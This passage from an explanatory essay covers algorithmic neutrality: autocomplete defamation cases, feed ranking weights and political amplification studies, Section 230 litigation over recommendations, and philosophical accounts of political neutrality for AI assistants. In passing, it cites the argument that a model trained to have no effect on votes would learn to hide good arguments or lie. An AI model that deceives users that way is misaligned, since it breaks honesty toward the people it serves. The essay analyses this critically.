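Google also suggests search terms before it shows any results. A businessman in Germany who sold food supplements and cosmetics found that Google's autocomplete feature added "Scientology" and "fraud" when people typed his name. He said that he had nothing to do with Scientology and that nobody was investigating him for fraud. Google again defended itself by pointing to an automatic rule, saying that the program only showed what other people had searched for.

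Two courts in Cologne accepted this, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected it in May 2013. It ruled that the suggestions were Google's own content because Google's program had produced them, and that readers would take them to imply a real connection. But it did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance. Google would be liable only if it failed to act after someone told it that a suggestion violated their rights.

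This is roughly the duty that Kenneth Zeran wanted an American court to impose on AOL, and it suits an automatic rule fairly well. Google could not have known what its program would show for every name in Germany. Once the man complained, Google did know, and it could no longer justify leaving the word "fraud" beside his name by saying that the program was automatic. A Munich court has since considered the same defence for whole sentences generated by AI Overviews.

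## Social media feeds that claim only to reflect what users want

Unlike Google's search engine, Facebook, TikTok and X show people posts without a search. The companies have to guess what to show each person, mostly from how that person and others have behaved before. This lets them say that the users themselves are responsible for what appears. In 2020 Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote that platforms like Facebook "hold up a mirror to society", and that whatever is good, bad or ugly in society will therefore appear on them too.

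The mirror comparison combines the claim that a feed treats every post alike, whether it is about football or terrorism, with the claim that a feed shows people what they want. Either is possible without the other. A feed that puts the newest posts first treats them all alike but may bore everybody, while a friend who knows your taste could choose posts you would love without following any rule.

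### How a feed ranks posts

When you open the app, the company's software gathers hundreds or thousands of posts it could show you. For each one, it predicts how likely you are to react in ways such as liking, replying to or reporting it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Further rules remove banned posts and stop one account from filling the screen.

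In 2023, Twitter, now X, published the weights it used to rank posts. It multiplied the predicted chance of each user response by a weight, then added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then responded to 75. A report had a weight of minus 369, so even a small chance of one could greatly lower a post's rank. The code that X released in January 2026 still adds up weighted predictions in this way.

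Suppose you have a 20% chance of liking a friend's photograph of her dog and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry post about immigration, the chances are 4% and 5%. Twitter's weights are 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so the photograph scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235, and the angry post ranks above it with 0.695. If likes and replies each had a weight of 1, the photograph would rank first, with 0.21 to the angry post's 0.09. The order changes even though your tastes don't, because it also depends on the weights, which somebody at the company has to choose, as with a search engine.

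The predictions fit the mirror claim better. Cernavskis explains that if engineers wrote a feed's rules by hand, they would build in their own assumptions about what people want to see. Companies mostly use machine learning instead, so their models learn to make predictions from very large amounts of data, and no engineer has to decide that you like dogs. A company can also run experiments to find the weights that work best, but it has to decide what "best" means. It could aim for more time spent in the app or for more satisfied users, which are different goals.

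In 2017 Facebook began to count an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts, according to internal documents that the *Washington Post* described in 2021. It later reduced the weight of the angry face in steps, reaching zero in 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and used Facebook as much as before. Since the company changed what people saw by changing a weight, it is hard to see how the earlier feed could have reflected only what they wanted.

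### Reacting to a post and wanting it

Most drivers slow down to look at a crash, but few would choose a route to work with more crashes on it. Similarly, users may react to posts they don't want more of, so a feed that infers what they want from their reactions can get it wrong.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed users what they wanted. In February 2023 they asked about 800 users to judge tweets the algorithm had chosen for them and the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which is some evidence that it did. But they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Of those tweets, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the political tweets in the newest-first feed, and reading them made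 users feel worse about the other political side.

One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. When the researchers tried this, the tweets people saw were less angry, but fewer may have come from the other side. A company would still have to decide whether reducing anger mattered more than showing people tweets from the other side.

### Whether feeds favour one side

A feed could also give one political side a bigger audience than the other. Twitter could check this because it kept a random 1% of users on a newest-first feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of them Twitter employees, compared the two groups to measure how much further politicians' tweets reached among users with the ranked feed. An amplification of 0% means no difference, and 100% means twice the reach.

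In six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%, and in Britain it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%.

So the ranking was not neutral in effect, at least if a newest-first feed is the right baseline. But the study did not establish why. Conservative politicians may have written tweets that more people reacted to, in which case Twitter could say it was reflecting its users accurately. Twitter would still have to defend giving those reactions so much weight. The study is not evidence that anyone at Twitter meant to help the right.

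An unequal audience matters more if it changes what people think, but the largest experiments on Facebook found little sign of that. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 consenting Facebook users for three months around the 2020 American election. They moved some to a newest-first feed and left the others on the usual one. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the site. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language. Their political attitudes hardly differed from those of people on the usual feed. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on their opinions.

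Meta worked with the academics on these studies, and it had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that these measures changed the usual feed during the experiment, so the feed may have looked better than it normally was. More basically, everyone had been using the ranked feed for years, so taking it away for three months tests whether its effects wear off, not whether it had any.

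*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which nearly 5,000 American X users were randomly assigned to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the newest-first feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on several questions, including which policies mattered most and whether the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were acceptable, but people who moved the other way did not become less conservative. The feed didn't change which party people said they supported.

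The researchers offer a plausible reason for the difference. The ranked feed showed people more conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Because they now followed those accounts, they still saw them after switching to a newest-first feed. This weakens the claim that feeds only reflect what users want, since the feed had helped produce the preferences it was supposed to reflect. The same process may also help explain why the Facebook experiments found so little, though Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were different enough that nobody can be sure.

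### "Soccer, Picasso, or plumbers"

American courts have considered the claim that feeds only reflect what users want mostly in lawsuits over terrorism. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook had helped Hamas by recommending the group's posts and supporters to people likely to be interested. A federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 barred the claims, because it protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's information. The majority reasoned that the algorithms used the same objective factors to match any content with users, whether it was about "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers".

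Judge Katzmann dissented on this point. He argued that when Facebook suggests that two people become friends, it sends a message of its own. This seems right, although the message is only that the two might get on, and doesn't encourage them to join Hamas.

ISIS gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, at a Paris café in November 2015. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube's algorithms had recommended ISIS videos. In *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided the Roommates.com case, held that Section 230 barred most of their claims because the algorithms treated ISIS videos no differently from anyone else's. The law did not bar a claim that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, but that claim failed because the family had not alleged that Google had any motive except money. Judge Berzon agreed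 with the result only because earlier decisions required it and urged the full court to reconsider whether Section 230 covers recommendations by machine learning.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Twitter, Google and Facebook had not aided an ISIS gunman's attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of a man killed in the attack had sued the companies. Justice Thomas described their recommendation algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content", and said the companies had set up a system and then watched like bystanders. The Court sent the Gonzalez case back without deciding whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

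The companies gave ISIS no special treatment, which is a good reason to deny that they were trying to help it but a much weaker reason to deny that they had a part in what people saw. A rule that promotes whatever keeps people watching will probably do more for whoever makes the more gripping videos, even if it applies equally to everyone. The company that chose the rule can foresee this without having any view about terrorism.

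### A publisher's own speech

While companies were defending their feeds as neutral toward content, Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Trade groups for the companies, including NetChoice, argued that a feed is the company's own expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that the First Amendment protects it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds such as Facebook's main one, where the company applies its own standards for what to remove or demote. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered what else the laws might cover.

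Less than two months later, another appeals court used that reasoning against TikTok. Nylah Anderson was ten when she died after trying the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it on her For You Page, the app's main feed. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court held that if a feed is the company's own expression, it is not just information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 did not protect the recommendation. Parts of her mother's lawsuit could continue.

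Critics say the companies are inconsistent, because they call a feed their own speech when a state tries to regulate it but somebody else's speech when they might be held responsible for a child's death. On this view, the companies claim the same freedom as a newspaper without accepting the same liability.

The companies have a decent legal answer, which is that the law lets them express themselves through their choices and still protects them from liability for other people's words. The editor of a letters page expresses something by choosing the letters, even though readers wrote them. A newspaper can be liable for a libellous letter because it published it, but Section 230 removes that liability for online services. Congress also wanted those services to take down offensive posts, which requires judgment.

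In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a third appeals court took this side. The daughter of Clementa Pinckney, the pastor who was among the nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015, argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. The court held that arranging and sorting other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 protected Meta. If *Anderson* is right, a service that removes some posts and promotes others might lose its protection for everything left in the feed. Congress was trying to solve a similar problem after the Prodigy case.

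However, the defence works only if the company stops claiming that its feed merely reflects what users want, because comparing itself to an editor means accepting that it chooses what to show. If it insists that it doesn't choose, it may lose some of its constitutional protection, because the majority in *Moody* expressly left open the case of a feed that responds "solely to how users act online". A company can consistently say that it is an editor and that Congress has protected it from liability, but that position isn't neutral.

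Cernavskis thinks courts on both sides are wrong to treat "the algorithm" as one thing, since a company may use one algorithm to recommend posts and another to filter spam. She proposes that courts examine each tool separately, as the Ninth Circuit did with Roommates.com's menus and comment box. This would take more work, but it would let a court treat a search box that returns the blackout video on request differently from a feed that recommends it to a ten-year-old who hadn't searched for it.

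The worst harm linked to a feed was in Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country from August 2017. Soldiers and nationalists had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years, and in 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Soldiers burned the villages, and it is hard to separate what the ranking added from what people would have posted and shared anyway. Two Rohingya women sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims, though several judges worried that courts read the law too broadly, according to Daily Journal's *9th Circuit judges question scope of Section 230 protections* (2026). A critical commentary, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question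 Section 230*, objects that the judges raised that law themselves when the lower court had not relied on it. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June, as Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

### Suing over the design

Lawyers for families increasingly sue over features such as autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, rather than over content. They argue that these features would harm a child whatever the videos were about. In effect, they are using the companies' own claim of neutrality. If the software treats all content alike, it is easier to argue that the software, rather than the content, caused the harm.

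The first of these cases to reach a verdict was in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent (EPIC, *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Damages totaled $6 million, half of it punitive. Meta was to pay 70% and Google the rest.

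Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument is partly right, because autoplay wouldn't keep anyone watching without videos to play. But a site could show the same videos and stop after each one, so autoplay may also have contributed to the harm.

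Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected Meta's argument on 9 June. She wrote that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding that K.G.M.'s harms "flowed directly" from YouTube's design. Meta and Google both filed notices of appeal in July. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) notes that the outcome could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. The verdict is one jury's view of one woman's case, and it doesn't establish how many other children these features have harmed.

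Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland who is handling thousands of related lawsuits against Meta and other companies, has drawn the line between design and content less favorably to the plaintiffs. She ruled that Section 230 bars some of the claims, because many features are part of how Meta publishes its users' posts, but she let others continue. Meta appealed immediately, arguing that the law gives it immunity from being sued at all, so it should not have to go through a trial before a higher court can review her ruling.

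The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 10 August 2026. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), it held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from suit, so a company whose Section 230 defence is rejected must normally wait until the case is over to appeal. Judge Nguyen wrote that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare somebody a trial, as it did in an antitrust law that mentions the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". The court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the features.

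Mike Masnick (2026), who founded the technology site Techdirt, argues in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* that Section 230's main benefit was to end bad lawsuits early. He quotes Judge Kozinski's warning in the Roommates.com case that websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". He also notes that the statute says "no cause of action may be brought", and cites the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says Congress added those words to prevent litigation. The Ninth Circuit answered that the words may be there only to cover lawsuits that seek a court order instead of damages.

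Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, makes a similar objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. She is less worried about Meta, which can afford lawyers, than about small services that will delete users' posts to avoid a long case. This risk is serious but easy to overstate, because a judge can still dismiss a lawsuit under Section 230 at the start, and the ruling matters only when the judge has refused. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, explains that companies have to wait to appeal because a defendant who could appeal each decision separately could make a case last almost indefinitely.

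Once the appeal was over, the states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland that month, in a trial that lasted little more than a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states, subject to the court's approval (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta denied wrongdoing (BHRRC, 2026, *Meta agrees up to USD17bn settlement in social media addiction case*), so the settlement does not establish that its products harmed anyone.

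The agreement does show that Meta can build its products differently. The company agreed to daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts that invite children to compare themselves with others. Meta said that about 30% of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok introduce similar restrictions and together pay a matching sum. It presumably expects that, without such restrictions on TikTok, teenagers will switch to it when their hour on Instagram runs out.

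## Whether a language model could be neutral between views

Users, not Meta, write the posts on Instagram, but an AI assistant writes its own answers, so its builder can't say that the opinions in them are somebody else's. The builder can still say that the answers contain no opinions and that the assistant is neutral between views.

Suppose someone in an American state that executes murderers asks an assistant whether the state should abolish the death penalty. The assistant could respond in at least four ways:

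- *A refusal.* It declines to discuss the subject.
- *Bare facts.* It reports how many people the state has executed, what their trials cost and how many prisoners on death row turned out to be innocent.
- *A survey of views.* It explains that supporters think some murderers deserve to die, and that opponents think the state shouldn't kill and will sometimes kill the wrong person.
- *A verdict.* It says yes or no and gives reasons.

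The verdict takes a side. Each of the other three might be considered neutral, and a company that calls its assistant neutral could mean any of them.

### What neutrality asks of an answer

An answer is neutral between views if it doesn't favour one over the others. To apply this definition, one has to say which views count and what it means to favour a view. People often skip that step and talk about accuracy, balance or fairness instead.

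An assistant could state only accurate facts and still favour abolition, for example by describing the innocent prisoners and leaving out what the guilty ones did. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Jonathan Stray, 2025) lists several ways to mislead people with true statements, including omission, cherry-picking and framing.

Balance usually means equal space, but an assistant could give each side two paragraphs and still favor one by filling the other's with weak arguments. Equal space can also give too much weight to a view that hardly anyone holds. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) instead uses the standard in Wikipedia's policy, which is that an article should present all significant views fairly and proportionally and not exaggerate fringe ones.

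Neutrality can also be unfair. In an example by the philosopher Alan Montefiore, two children each ask their father to back them in a quarrel, and he stays out of it, knowing that the older and stronger child will win. As Iwasa explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used this example to separate neutrality from fairness. The father may be neutral, but the younger child still has reason to call him unfair.

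What counts as neutral also depends on the request. If a user asks for a speech in favour of abolition, an assistant can write one without taking a side, provided it would write the opposite speech just as readily. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) sets out standards for neutral answers, based on interviews with senior experts. The standards apply to the request and the answer together, and an assistant fails them if it refuses a user's request to argue for a view.

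### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can avoid favouring some political views over others. Their theoretical argument has four premises:

1. Neutrality itself endorses certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
2. There is no neutral point between left and right, because the moderate middle is a position too.
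3. Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
4. Nobody can fully check whether someone was neutral, because intentions are hidden and effects are uncertain.

The premise about tolerance is true, but it doesn't rule out neutrality between particular views. A builder whose assistant surveys views on the death penalty presumably thinks that people should hear both sides. Supporters and opponents can share that value, so it doesn't favour either of them. Patten, who pointed out that the reasons for neutrality are often not neutral, adds that neutrality need not extend to every view. A school that believes in democracy can invite both candidates in an election to speak and be neutral between them, though it isn't neutral about democracy. Fisher and colleagues concede that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that these rest on values such as tolerance.

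The premise is more convincing when the sides disagree about the value that neutrality rests on. An essay published by AI and Faith gives the example of a person asking an assistant whether to put career or family first. An answer that treats this as a matter of personal preference may be intended as neutral, but it already favours autonomy over duty, and a Confucian or a Stoic would object.

Iwasa supports the premise about the middle with some arithmetic. Imagine that a state supplies some good, that one citizen wants –4 units of it and another wants 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third citizen then arrives who wants exactly 1, the same policy gives that citizen everything and the others a compromise. With many citizens there is almost never an amount equally far from what each of them wants. (The state could supply 1,000 units, which is about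 equally far from everybody's wishes, but nobody wants that.)

This is a good argument against an assistant that responds with a compromise between opposing views. Some people would keep the death penalty only for the worst murders, and others on both sides reject that position. But an assistant doesn't have to settle on one policy, as a state does. It can describe several positions without finding a midpoint, although it still has to decide which to include and which to put first.

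The premise about doing nothing fits the refusal, because if the assistant won't discuss the death penalty, the law stays as it is, which suits the people who like it. It is harder to say whether this amounts to favouring them. By Raz's strict definition, you are neutral only if you can affect the parties' fortunes, you help or hinder them equally, and you do so because the effect is equal. He tested this on the example of Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have supplied something that only one of them lacked. If withholding it counts as hindering that country, Uruguay has to start supplying one side to be neutral, which most people would call breaking its neutrality.

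Raz concluded that the answer depends on a baseline, and that we have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. The philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the two armies had reasonable expectations about who would help them, which provide the baseline. Iwasa answers that reasonable people can expect different things. The same problem arises for an assistant. The refusal changes nothing compared with a world that has no assistants, but compared with an assistant that answers nearly every other question, it withholds something, and whichever side had the better arguments loses by it. So silence can favour the stronger side, but we need a baseline to say when it does.

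The last premise, that nobody can fully check, is about what we can know, so it doesn't show that a model isn't neutral. A coin may be fair even if nobody has time to toss it often enough to be sure. Some kinds of neutrality are also easier to check than others. Anyone at the village meeting about the bypass could see that both sides got five minutes. A reader can likewise check whether the survey gives each side its best argument and hedges both equally, without knowing what the builder intended or how the reader's neighbours will vote.

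Fisher and colleagues add some technical reasons. The people who write the training text and rate a model's answers have their own leanings. Because a model's answers vary at random, one that is neutral on average may still slant a particular answer. These are good reasons to expect any assistant to fall short of neutrality. But calling an answer slanted requires some idea of an unslanted one, so this part of the argument relies on the concept that the rest of it attacks.

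### Neutral between which views, and by what measure

The four premises refute the claim that an assistant could be neutral between all views in every respect. They don't show that the idea of neutrality is incoherent. A survey can be neutral between keeping and abolishing the death penalty in how carefully it states each case, without being neutral in how it changes people's votes. Search engines had a similar problem, because the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each part of it should count.

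The American philosopher John Rawls accepted that the state should be neutral in aim between "comprehensive doctrines", or general views of how to live, but he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which views people take up. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which discusses Rawls and Raz, argues that inconsistent definitions of values such as fairness and neutrality need not stop people from building responsible AI.

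Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that builders can get closer to neutrality even if they can't fully achieve it, and they quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". This is sensible advice, but Raz is an awkward source for it because, according to Iwasa, he argued that a state can't even approximate neutrality between its citizens' ideas of a good life. If two baselines give opposite results, a change that increases neutrality by one may reduce it by the other.

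Neutrality may be easier for an assistant than for the state Raz discussed. He was considering a conflict that involves "the whole of life", in which almost anything the state does will help somebody. He also described a narrower neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of their conflict. A country that stops selling weapons to both sides but keeps selling food to one is neutral in this narrower sense. A question about the death penalty involves a fairly narrow conflict. Once people agree on the positions and on how to measure neutrality, they can say that one answer is more neutral than another.

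Philosophical papers from 2026 differ on whether such an agreement would be worth having. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, would rather drop the word "bias" for most of what language models write, because it implies that an unbiased position exists. They argue that a model's output always reflects some position, and that its builders should state that position so that others can dispute it. Their argument comes from feminist philosophy of science, which has long criticised the idea that anyone can see the world from no particular position.

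Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own class, race or religion, which nobody can really do. A language model has no class or religion, but it has learned from the writing of people who have both, so Neuman suggests that it might offer a "view from everywhere". Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a view from everywhere is still a view from somewhere. Neuman partly agrees, and warns that if a model's answers are always about rights, tolerance and inclusion, they may reflect the morality of a particular time and place. Calling that morality unbiased would make it the standard for judging all others. The warning seems better supported than the hope, because a model's training text does not represent everyone equally and its builder then shapes the model further.

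### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to an assistant as a whole, and one to all the assistants on the market.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Answer | Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the date of the last execution | The user may be confused, or read the fact as an endorsement |
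| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views may look as good as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | It takes a side but labels the answer as slanted | The answer may still sway people |
| Assistant | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't adapt to the user |
| Assistant | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's leanings | It reinforces what people already think |
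| Assistant | System transparency | The builder publishes the assistant's known leanings | People may be swayed anyway |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer assistants with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers, and some views may lack the money to compete |

They judge each technique by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves the user in control. None passes on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on control, but an assistant could satisfy it by giving every user the same slanted verdict on the death penalty. Under reflective neutrality, the assistant would tell a supporter of the death penalty that executions are right and an opponent that executions are wrong, which treats the two users alike but takes a side in every answer.

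Reasonable pluralism, the survey of views, fits the ordinary meaning of neutrality best, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Rawls deliberately left the word vague, and Fisher and colleagues call any definition contentious. They had to choose one themselves when they tested several models, and they decided that a model should answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without surveying views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave several views on 68.8% of these questions. Treating human rights as settled is defensible, but the Declaration includes a right to life, which opponents of the death penalty often cite. An assistant that treats that right as beyond dispute may have to explain why the death penalty is still an open question.

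One could leave the decision to experts. Under the standards that Goldfarb and colleagues developed, an answer fails if it treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. Two specialists separately applied the standards to about 160 answers. Their agreement on which ones were neutral was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed somewhat less about which way the other answers leaned. So experts can apply a shared standard fairly consistently, but this doesn't make it the right standard. The researchers acknowledge that a different panel might have set another, and they describe an answer that passes as only "approximately" neutral.

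Alternatively, the people affected could decide. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare this approach with leaving the decision to experts, and doubt that either is enough alone. Experts can't prove that their values are correct, and a majority can impose its values on everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and adding safeguards against any company monopolising AI.

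### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes measuring neutrality by asking people on each side. He argues that on a controversial question, an assistant should give the answer that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, which he calls "maximum equal approval". People approve of an answer in this sense if they think it fairly includes their view among others, even if they dislike the rest of it.

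With invented approval figures for the four answers about the death penalty, the verdict being one for abolition, the method works like this:

| Answer | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Bare facts | 52% | 68% | 16 |
| Survey of views | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| Verdict | 24% | 80% | 56 |

The first step is to discard any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. This removes the refusal, because the survey does better with both sides. Without this step the refusal would win, since both sides dislike it equally. The other three answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier, meaning that switching from one to another always leaves somebody worse off. The second step is to pick the answer on the frontier with the smallest difference between the two sides, which is the survey.

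Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including the death penalty. Participants stated their position on an issue, then read one answer by a model and rated it. The researchers converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 1. Answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side and 0.69 among people on the more liberal side. Answers that argued only for the participant's own side scored slightly higher, at about 0.75. The two-sided answer was the best by Stray's standard on 60% of the issues.

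These results are encouraging because they suggest that partisans don't only want to hear that they are right, but some cases are harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservative approval fell by 26% when the answer also included the other side. One participant objected to a two-sided answer about school vouchers, saying that there were no two sides because supporters of vouchers were simply wrong. Stray expects that on some questions, such as whether Israel's war in Gaza was a genocide, even the best answer might satisfy only a fifth of each side.

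An answer could also win equal approval by being bland. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that when people's values really conflict, the conflict should stay visible. Neuman similarly warns that one moderate answer can hide that people hold several incompatible views. Stray's method guards against bland answers only if people notice when an assistant has weakened their case and rate the answer lower.

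Fisher and colleagues' argument still applies to the method, which isn't meant to avoid it. The method rests on a value, which Stray describes as the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, not the equal merit of the views. Under the method, a good answer may also change people's minds.

### When one side is wrong about the facts

A neutral assistant could still change people's minds. Stray points out that a model trained to have no effect on how people vote would learn to hide good arguments, or even to lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone. He describes an experiment in which talking with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. He argues that this result alone doesn't show bias, because it matters whether good arguments or misleading ones persuaded them.

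So neutrality of effect conflicts with accuracy whenever the facts help one side, but an assistant can be accurate and still stay neutral about values. Studies in several American states have found that seeking the death penalty costs more than imprisoning a murderer for life, mainly because the trials and appeals are longer. An assistant can say so without saying whether the state should abolish the death penalty, because someone may reasonably think that justice is worth the money.

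Equal approval can favor a vague answer over an accurate one. Suppose the user asks only whether executions save money, and many supporters of the death penalty believe they do. An accurate answer might win approval from 45% of supporters and 85% of opponents, while a vague one that calls the matter disputed gets 60% from both. Both answers are on the frontier, and the method picks the vague one. Stray and colleagues hope such cases will be rare, because most real controversies involve values and people tend to object to misleading arguments from the other side. They may be right, but their study deliberately used questions about values, so it didn't test this.

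The simplest fix is to require accuracy first and then seek equal approval only among accurate answers. Kazeev and Phan (2026) defend such a rule in *Position*: an assistant must be factually accurate, honest and lawful, and accommodates different values only within those limits. A Manhattan Institute report likewise recommends accuracy about facts and neutrality between "lawful normative views". Under such a rule, the assistant would say that executions cost more, whatever supporters of the death penalty thought of that answer.

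The repair still leaves the builder to decide which facts are settled. The cost of executions is fairly easy to establish, but whether they deter murder is much harder. An assistant will present its makers' opinions as facts if the builder treats too much as settled, and will present nonsense as one side of a debate if the builder treats too little as settled. Critics also complained that nonsense was presented as one side of a debate under the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that from 1949 required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to *AI’s Political Architecture*, many people believe that the rule led stations to avoid such issues altogether.

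### Third sides and small minorities

Some people would keep the death penalty only for terrorists and mass murderers, which adds a third side to the debate. Suppose one answer wins approval from 64% of supporters, 62% of opponents and 54% of this third group, while another gets 53%, 52% and 55%. The second answer's approval is more equal, with a gap of 3 points between its highest and lowest figures, compared with 10 for the first. But its approval is at least 10 points lower in each of the two larger groups and only one point higher in the third. A builder could instead choose the answer with the highest minimum approval, which is the first, at 54%. Stray and colleagues found that the choice between such measures made little difference in their study, but they tested only two sides at a time.

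Small groups pose a harder problem, because equal approval gives every recognised side the same weight, whatever its size. If, for example, 3% of people want drug dealers executed, the builder must decide whether to count them as a side. Their approval then matters either as much as that of any larger side or not at all.

Stray and colleagues suggest a way to decide which views an answer should include. The builder sets the number of sides an answer can cover, and any group of like-minded people gets a place if its share of the population is at least one divided by that number. With 1,000 people and three sides, a group needs at least 334 members. To guarantee a place for a group of 30, an answer would have to cover 34 sides, which would make it too long to be readable.

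This rule depends on how many people hold a view, so nobody has to judge whether the view is reasonable. But prisoners on death row and the families of murder victims are both tiny groups, and the rule could leave out either group's views on executions. Stray's original proposal mentions that a view might also deserve a place because it is "consequential to many people". That would help a small group only if its view mattered to many others, so a builder that wanted to include the prisoners or the families would have to make that decision itself.

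## How training and default settings put values into an AI assistant

A company that trains an assistant rarely decides directly how much the views of a particular group, such as death-row prisoners, should count. It settles most of these questions indirectly, through many smaller decisions, including which websites to train on and whom to pay to rate answers.

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her father wants her to take over the family shop, but she has been offered a job in another city, and she asks what to do. One answer might start with what she wants from her life, and another with what she owes her father. Both could cover everything that matters without saying anything false. The answer she gets is an example of default behaviour, which is what an assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said what it should do.

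### The text, the rules and the raters

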